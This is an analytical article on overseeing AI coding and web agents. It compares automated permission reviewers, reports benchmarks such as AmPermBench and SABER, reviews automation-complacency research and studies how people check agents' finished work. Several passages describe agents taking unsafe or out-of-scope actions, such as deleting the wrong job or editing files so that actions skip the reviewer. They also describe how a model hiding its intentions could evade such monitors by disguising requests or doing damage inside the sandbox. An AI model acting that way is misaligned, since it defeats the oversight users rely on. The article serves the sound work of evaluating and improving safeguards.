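These figures measure the agent and its reviewer together. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore suggests that OpenAI's Auto-review prevented about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It can't show how good the reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode is, because almost none of the attacks would have succeeded without it. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

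### Requests with more than one reading

An independent test found a much higher miss rate for auto mode. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each environment contained items the agent was allowed to change and similar ones it had to leave alone. In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The right job was job-dev-4812-a, but the list also contained job-dev-4812-s.

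The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 73.8 to 87.4 per cent. There were two main reasons, and Ji and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate them:

| | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 | 51 | 100% |
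| Actions that the reviewer checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The edits skipped the reviewer because Claude Code treated changes inside the project folder as routine editing. Ji and colleagues had stored the lists of jobs, services and files there. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list to remove the entry. It did so because editing was the most convenient tool available, not to evade the reviewer.

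Removing an entry from a list would not delete a file from most real storage services, so the test may exaggerate the damage such edits do. But some companies control their servers through files in a project, and an ordinary edit to those files can have serious consequences once other software acts on it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, most edits inside the project are still exempt from review.

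The ambiguous requests explain more of the gap, since the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it checked. It needed information about who owned job-dev-4812-s to identify the job as off limits, and auto mode removes the command output that might have shown this. The reviewer also refused 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, or 31.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's sample of ordinary work. It seems to have distinguished poorly between permitted and forbidden targets, rather than being too lenient in general.

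The reviewer may also rely too much on how broad a command looks. When the request named a single item, auto mode missed 94.4 per cent of unsafe actions, compared with 77.6 per cent for the broadest requests. This evidence is weak because the mix of tasks differed between the groups and the intervals overlap, although Ji and colleagues state that they don't.

Auto mode made little difference to the number of tasks the agent completed safely. Of 128 tasks, the agent safely completed 38 (29.7 per cent) with no reviewer and 42 (32.8 per cent) with auto mode. With only one run of each task, a difference of four could easily be chance.

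Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that were easy to misread, while Anthropic collected cases of overreach from its employees' normal work, so the 81 per cent does not correct Anthropic's 17 per cent. A developer whose requests are usually clear should expect fewer misses than in AmPermBench, and one who often makes vague requests on a shared system, such as "clean up the old stuff", may see a miss rate above 17 per cent. The AmPermBench test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the reviewer's model and the information it receives.

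### Harm in the code that a command runs

Even when the request is clear, an automated reviewer, like a person who sees only the words "cargo build", may be unable to tell what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a standard way to remove old build files and compile a program again. A separate file, the Makefile, determines whether the command deletes only the build files or deletes the source code and the project's history.

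Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of ordinary development requests that could lead to harm such as leaked passwords or deleted data. With auto mode, 14.8 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7 per cent without a reviewer. The share completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 44.0 per cent. Someone has to deal with the unfinished tasks, which may offset some of the repair work that the reviewer prevents.

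These results may not apply to the product Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's software, but with a different agent model and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The agent without a reviewer also ran in simpler software, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers then wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6 per cent with no reviewer.

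A stricter reviewer wouldn't have helped much. When Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the full conversation but no information about the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6 per cent, but the reviewer was blocking more commands of all kinds, including 61.8 per cent of the safe twins.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access before the agent receives any result. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which connections it tried to make. The reviewer gets a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

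With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe twins. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, the harm rate fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on these tasks and from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER. The SABER figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues designed their 102 tasks around the kind of harm that Caper can detect.

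Caper adds little delay. The reviewer typically takes 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the report. But Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the container, such as an email or a change to a live database, so it works best for the damage that people can already repair most easily. A malicious tool could also run harmlessly during the trial run and do damage later.

Most of the harm in these tests happened inside the project, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, most of it would never reach OpenAI's reviewer in its standard setup. Codex sends an action for review only when it needs to leave the sandbox, which is why Auto-review causes few interruptions and also why it misses damage inside the project.

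### When users go back to approving by hand

Anthropic describes the 17 per cent miss rate as a large improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They also don't expect it to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model might make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

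The customers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic follow similar advice. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for short jobs but checks each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

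These users still make decisions, but fewer. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building his own version, in which a small model approved about 90 per cent of actions and sent the rest to a person over Slack. He now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests to review. Magnussen's team used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, which he describes as tedious.

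Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, and none of them reports how many hours they save. Vorwerck's article includes one measurement from Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 contained at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce roughly the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 safe actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Somebody would have to read Gusto's refusals to find out whether they were right.

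Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, but more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode. If the automated reviewer caused the increase, these users' colleagues also had about 25 per cent more pull requests from them to review.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence about harm comes from sessions in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

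The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. They also don't show which mode had the lower risk overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, for example, the rates of 6.3 and 2.4 per cent would give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode.

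This could happen if the system flags attempts as well as completed actions. Blocking an agent's attempt to delete a database would then add a flagged but harmless session to the auto mode group, which would lower the percentage without making any other session safer. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag.

The two groups also contained different people doing different work. Auto mode became the default only in August, so its users in May and June had generally chosen it. Someone like Kunsman, who switches to checking by hand for production systems, would put his riskiest sessions in the manual group. Manual approval could then look more dangerous just because people use it for more dangerous work. Auto mode could instead look more dangerous if the people who chose it gave their agents longer and more ambitious tasks.

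A model graded both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic reports no comparison with human grades. Ji and colleagues also used a model to grade actions in AmPermBench, but a person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gap between the modes. But a grader could create a gap by treating one mode's sessions more leniently, which might happen if the session record reveals which mode the user had chosen.

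The result is still compatible with the study of 1,053 testers, in which people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. It is reasonable to think that auto mode prevents some serious harm that inattentive users would allow, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is too uncertain to estimate how much harm it prevents.

Anthropic could get a better estimate from its August change of default, which moved many people into auto mode who had not chosen it. Comparing all of their sessions from before and after the change, flagged by the safety system or not, would remove much of the bias from users choosing their own mode. New models released around the same time could still affect the result, so the best test would switch the default for a random half of users first.

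## Why people check less when a system is reliable

With a sandbox and an automated reviewer, a developer may work for hours without interruption. In OpenAI's illustration, 10,000 actions interrupted a person only three times. The developer is still responsible for the other 9,997 actions but has little reason to look at any one of them. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people supervise dependable machines in factories, cockpits and cars.

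### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, is about control rooms in industrial plants. It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for faults, and automation makes them worse at taking over.

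Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms. But somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months is unlikely to check. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

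A plant installs a computer to make certain decisions better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so the operator can't follow it in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A developer is in much the same position when an agent changes 40 files in five minutes.

Taking over from an automatic system requires practice and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state, and someone who only watches loses both. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training,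 because their operators get so little practice.

Some of this applies only partly to agents. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a coding agent can usually stop without much disruption. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, and Claude Code does something similar when it returns to approval prompts after repeated refusals. An agent also leaves a record that a developer can read later with fresh attention. The half-hour limit on sustained attention matters most when someone is monitoring an agent live and it might do something irreversible.

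### Experiments on monitoring reliable machines

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this kind of complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the system caught stayed the same throughout, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

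After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability changed every ten minutes. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so people seem to have paid less attention because the system was predictable, not only because it performed well. The changing reliability gave the other group a reason to keep checking.

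When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from dividing attention between tasks. That is a problem for supervising agents, because people delegate work to agents mainly so they can do something else in the meantime.

Skitka's experiments for NASA compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In one of them, reported in *Automation*, 80 students used a flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

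| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |

The aid improved students' overall score but made them about 13 times as likely to miss an event it didn't announce. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent, which doesn't match the average of 2.44 misses.) Whether the aid does more good than harm depends on whether it tends to miss the dangerous events.

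The students' supervision also produced a net gain of less than one correct response per 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, so a machine that always followed it would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but got about five of the other 88 events wrong.

Students with the aid found the task just as difficult, reported just as much effort, and didn't steer any better. An automated reviewer might likewise remove prompts without making a developer feel less busy.

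On average, the students thought the aid had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent, so too much faith in it doesn't explain the misses. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility missed more. Telling developers that an automated reviewer is imperfect may therefore do little good if they still feel that checking is the reviewer's job.

These participants were students working for course credit, but broader research has found similar problems when automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to examine the effects of machines taking over more of a task, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation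 and worse at coping when the automation failed. The lower workload differs from Skitka's result, so a guardrail may well reduce the effort of routine supervision while still making failures harder to handle.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, which is a good reason not to apply the percentages to software development. The general pattern is easier to believe because it also appears in driving.

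In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers described becoming complacent over time with Autopilot, the company's standard driver assistance. They took their eyes off the road for long stretches, in one case for 44 miles, and did other tasks, such as working on a laptop. The interviews gave no evidence of complacency with FSD Beta, a test version of more ambitious software. This may be because FSD Beta made mistakes often enough to keep drivers alert, though people who volunteer to test such software may also be more attentive.

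People can also become less watchful without deciding to. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports an experiment in which people felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when they supervised an automated drive than when they drove themselves.

### When checking less is the right decision

A person can miss a failure without being careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. Calling them complacent is justified only if they check less than they should, and judging that requires a standard for how much checking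 is enough.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how efficiently people could monitor a flight simulation and applies this standard to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse. Their poor monitoring may therefore have had another cause.

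The right remedy depends on why people miss errors. Alberdi (2009) warns that terms like "over-reliance" can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

For a single action by an agent, a simple version of the standard is to check when

*p × q × L > c*

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *q* is the chance that the check catches the harm, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose one command in 500 causes damage that takes eight hours to repair, and a developer who reads the commands catches half of the harmful ones. Each check then saves an average of 0.002 × 0.5 × 28,800 seconds, or about 29 seconds. If it takes ten seconds, it is worth doing.

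A sandbox lowers *L*. If it confines the damage to a project folder that the developer can restore in half an hour, a check saves only 1.8 seconds on average. An automated reviewer lowers *p*. If it stops 83 per cent of harmful commands, but damage from the rest would still take eight hours to repair, a check saves 4.9 seconds on average. In both cases, the developer is right to stop checking.

Checking is more worthwhile when the possible loss is very large. If a command could destroy a customer database that takes 200 hours to rebuild, a check saves about two minutes on average, even with the automated reviewer. It therefore makes sense for the engineer at Gusto to approve commands by hand on production systems, as long as he reads them.

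By the same arithmetic, a developer who has stopped paying attention may as well stop checking. With no guardrail, a check that catches only 5 per cent of the harmful commands in the eight-hour example takes ten seconds and saves an average of 2.9. But the danger is as great as before, so it makes more sense to improve the check or add a guardrail.

The rule can also lead to too little checking if the developer counts only their own losses. A developer who has to repair a billing program, but doesn't compensate the customers who received wrong invoices, will underestimate *L*.

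*p* is even harder to estimate. The first 300 commands have a 55 per cent chance of all being harmless if one command in 500 is harmful, and a 94 per cent chance if one in 5,000 is. A developer who has seen 300 harmless commands therefore can't tell which of these agents they have, although checking is worth ten times as much with the first. Unnoticed harm also makes an agent's record look better than it is. These problems are a reason to check a few actions at random even when checking isn't worthwhile under the rule, because random checks also improve the estimate of *p*.

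### Whether complacency can cancel the protection

A guardrail that makes people less watchful has to stop enough harm to make up for what they now miss. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions a person catches without the guardrail, *h′* the share they catch once they rely on it, and *r* the share the guardrail stops. Without the guardrail, 1 − *h* of the harmful actions get through. With it, an action has to get past both the guardrail and the person, so the guardrail helps if

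*(1 − r)(1 − h′) < 1 − h*

or, rearranged, if *r* is greater than *(h − h′) / (1 − h′)*.

| Person's catch rate without the guardrail | Person's catch rate with it | Share the guardrail must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

Complacency is a weak objection to guardrails when people already miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of them early in a session, so a guardrail that stopped more than 17 per cent would have left the testers safer even if they had stopped checking altogether.

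Careful people can end up less protected with an automated reviewer if they check less because of it. Suppose someone who used to catch 90 per cent of harmful actions now catches 10 per cent, and the reviewer stops 83 per cent, as Anthropic's did with real overreach. About 15 per cent of harmful actions would then get through, compared with 10 per cent before. This fits Anthropic's caution about auto mode for careful people.

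If people check less because they rely on a weak guardrail, more unsafe actions can get through than with no guardrail at all. On the deliberately ambiguous requests of AmPermBench, auto mode stopped only 19 per cent of unsafe actions. If a person caught 50 per cent of unsafe actions without auto mode but only 10 per cent when relying on it, the share getting through would rise from 50 to 73 per cent.

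The inequality treats all harmful actions as equally bad and assumes that the agent attempts the same number with or without the guardrail. It also assumes that a person is equally likely to catch the actions the guardrail stops and the ones it misses, which is false if the person and the guardrail tend to miss the same kinds of actions.

For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. In 50, the danger is obvious from the command, and in the other 50, it is hidden in a file that the command runs. An alert developer who reads only the commands catches all the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones, so *h* is 0.5. An automated reviewer that also relies on the command's wording stops 45 of the obvious ones, so *r* is 0.45. The developer then relaxes and catches only 10 of the obvious ones, so *h′* is 0.1.

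According to the formula, 49.5 harmful actions should get through, slightly fewer than the 50 that got through before the guardrail. But only five obvious ones are left for the developer to catch, and the developer stops just one of those. As a result, 54 harmful actions go ahead, four more than before, even though the guardrail passed the break-even test.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people and automated reviewers tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 137 (15 per cent) of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 it missed. If the testers and the reviewer had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116.

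The effect can be the opposite when the user has information the reviewer lacks. In AmPermBench's example of the stale job, a user who is still checking may immediately recognise the job that the reviewer couldn't identify. The inequality would then understate the protection.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

So far *h′* has been the catch rate of someone who relaxes but could concentrate if they had to. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because current agents erode the abilities people need to supervise them.

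Their argument extends Bainbridge's. When an agent does the work, its user gets less practice in looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting a plausible answer. Now watching the task instead of doing it, the user gradually loses track of what is going on and relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. When something then goes badly wrong, the user has neither the skill nor the understanding to step in. Beginners who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill at all.

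Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approval. A tired person is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If that approval counts as success in training, then without anyone intending it, the next agent may produce more plans like this, and people will examine them even less.

Experiments on monitoring support the claim that people pay less attention in the short term when a system is reliable. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers, as well as brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Essay writing is a different task from supervision, and the recordings don't establish that people would supervise an agent less well afterwards. The feedback loop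 is a hypothesis that the researchers have not tested.

The paper argues that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That difference is real, but people do adjust to machines whose failures they can see, as the drivers who stayed alert with Tesla's FSD Beta suggest. It is harder to adapt to failures that are rare or invisible.

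Guardrails could make people less attentive, because they give people fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing. They could also help people stay attentive by removing the repetitive prompts that cause approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some guardrails, including limits that save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

### Making people think before they approve

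Most of their other remedies ask more of the supervisor or the employer. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much time these would take, but it is fairly clear where the time would go:

| Remedy | How it works | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Committing first | The person records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Working out an answer independently |
| Reasoning questions | At high-stakes moments, the software asks something like what assumption the approval rests on | Answering before each such approval |
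| Planted errors | The organisation inserts known mistakes to see whether the person catches them | Preparing, judging and removing the mistakes |
| Unaided practice | The person regularly does the underlying task without AI | The task itself |
| Breaks and shifts | People stop for a rest or hand supervision to somebody else | Rest, handovers and extra staff |

Some of these are established practice in other fields. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines have learnt to encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills.

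It is less clear whether making people state a reason before they approve an action would help. No published trial seems to have tested this with people supervising AI agents, so the evidence is indirect. Some comes from another experiment by Skitka, in which 144 students used the same kind of flight simulator, alone or in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Skitka also trained them in one of three ways. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how to avoid it.

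Neither the word "Verify" nor having a second person made a difference, and telling people that they must check had no reliable effect. Teaching people about the tendency to over-rely did help, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.84 for those who were told only that they could check.

None of these measures reduced the number of events that people missed because the aid did not alert them. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a question in an approval prompt cannot help people catch a harmful action that the automated reviewer allowed without a prompt.

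Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having an additional person review consequential actions. The result for pairs suggests a possible problem with this, since each person may assume that the other is watching. But the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so a reviewer with no other job might do better.

Writing a reason takes more thought than seeing the word "Verify", so requiring one might work better. It could also become automatic, like Bainbridge's log, with people typing "needed for the task" every time. In the earlier experiment on prompt designs, people took longer and made better decisions with the more detailed prompts, but that was because they had better information, not because they had to justify their decisions.

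If writing a reason took 15 seconds, doing it for all 12 prompts in the billing example would add three minutes to a 22-minute job, more time than the prompts themselves took. Suppose written reasons raised a developer's catch rate from 10 to 50 per cent, and an automated reviewer already stopped 83 per cent of harmful commands. Each reason would then save an average of about 4 seconds of repair time if the damage took eight hours to repair, which is less than the 15 seconds spent writing it. It would save 98 seconds for the database that takes 200 hours to rebuild. So it makes sense to ask for reasons only before actions that could do great or irreversible damage.

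People may also resist measures meant to make them check more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance, and a developer who dislikes approval prompts can often switch them off. Suppose that requiring people to write reasons for their decisions raised the catch rate from 17 to 30 per cent among those who kept the prompts on. If more than 43 per cent of users responded by bypassing the prompts, the average catch rate across all users would fall below 17 per cent.

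Planted errors take less effort and directly measure *h′*. An employer can plant harmless fake commands, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep the operator awake, because the operator would stop trusting it, but planted commands aren't real failures. If one prompt out of 50 were a fake, a developer who answers 60 prompts a day would see about six fakes in a five-day week and, at ten seconds each, spend about a minute on them. The fakes would also make dangerous-looking commands less rare, which should make the real ones easier to catch.

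An employer could also use missed tests against people in performance reviews, and developers might learn to recognise the tests without getting better at spotting real danger. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Where an automated reviewer handles nearly all approvals, few approval prompts reach a person, so an employer would have to plant most of the test errors in the agent's finished work.

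## Reviewing the finished work

An agent can stay inside its sandbox, take only permitted actions and still get the task wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company asked it how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

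No permission rule would have prevented this, because looking up prices and adding them is harmless. An automatic check would have needed the right answer, which depended on things the participants had not said. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charges different prices on different days, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants realised this.

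Participants also changed their minds. Some added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu, and one who had asked for six recipes accepted five as "probably good enough". Software can't apply a standard that the user hasn't settled yet. It can check more of the work when people can state exactly what they want. A test can compare an invoice total with a known figure, and a machine-checked proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the figure or the specification is right.

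### Finding errors that the checks miss

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people judge code that has already passed its checks. Their 36 participants were 25 years old on average, and most rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a customer's charges and refunds. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt so that its code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the checks in two, with a comment that explained the problem.

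Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the agent's billing code, which ignored refunds and so showed a total of $50 for a customer who had paid $50 and got it all back. Only one of 12 fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. With a different choice of defects, the overall figure could easily have been 20 or 60 per cent.

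To find out what distinguished the successes, the researchers measured three kinds of oversight. They measured perceived oversight using ratings of how confident people were and how thoroughly they had checked. They measured behavioural oversight by actions such as inspecting the code or running examples, and effective oversight by whether people fixed the planted defect.

Reviewers' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating (79 per cent), the reviewer chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But they were useful only for comparing responses from the same person. People who generally rated themselves higher did not necessarily check more, so an employer couldn't use the ratings to identify careful reviewers.

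Time was a better guide to whether people resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't only reflect more careful checking. Successful tasks also had longer stretches without typing, which made up 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent in unsuccessful ones. Eye movements and heart activity did not reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

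Programming skill seemed to help people resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using agents did no better than the rest.

### Where the checking went wrong

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the required minimum. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got in each of the 71 tasks:

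| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect with a relevant check and fixed it | 26 |
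| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

A rule that people must test an agent's code before accepting it would have changed little, since at most six cases involved no extra checking. The largest group of failures came from checks that were too general. A common example is asking the agent to "check the code", which takes seconds and looks like supervision but leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong.

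People resolved 51 per cent of silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out, up from 28 per cent in the first half. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. If the feedback also helped, that part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, where nobody tells developers which errors they have just missed.

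A visible failure might also remind people that the agent can be wrong. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is thin evidence that a failure makes people alert and a single success undoes the effect, because the 1 of 11 comes from just six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

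The comparison with people who had not yet met a visible failure in that half of the session also makes the effect look smaller. They resolved 39 per cent of silent defects, so a failure immediately beforehand raised the rate by only about 11 points. Overall, the researchers found no difference between silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) and after one (40 per cent). (The two groups after a failure add up to 13 of 35, or 37 per cent, so the published figures don't quite agree.)

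Four of every six tasks contained a defect, which should have made participants more suspicious than a developer whose agent is usually right. But they were working on somebody else's small exercises, and one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would do more checking on more serious work.

### Better records of what the agent did

Agents usually leave a record of their plan, their actions and the pages they visited. In principle, a reviewer can use this record to find the step where things went wrong. Participants in the aquarium study found Magentic-UI's record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design a better one.

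Their second study, also with 12 people, compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements (such as a train ticket for a Friday) and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the list and about six and a half with the other two. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

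People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can give this impression because a step like "Find the ticket price" is sensible even if the agent took the price from the wrong page.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant part of the record. Another 12 people each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

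| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. They show that the new interface didn't help people recognise any more wrong answers. The whole gain in accuracy, two judgements out of 48, came from people no longer rejecting answers that were right.

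The interface may have saved a little time, about 5 per cent overall and 15 per cent when people correctly rejected an answer, but with 12 participants either difference could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, though also uncertain. One likely cause is that the interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent's record listed as met, even when the record was wrong.

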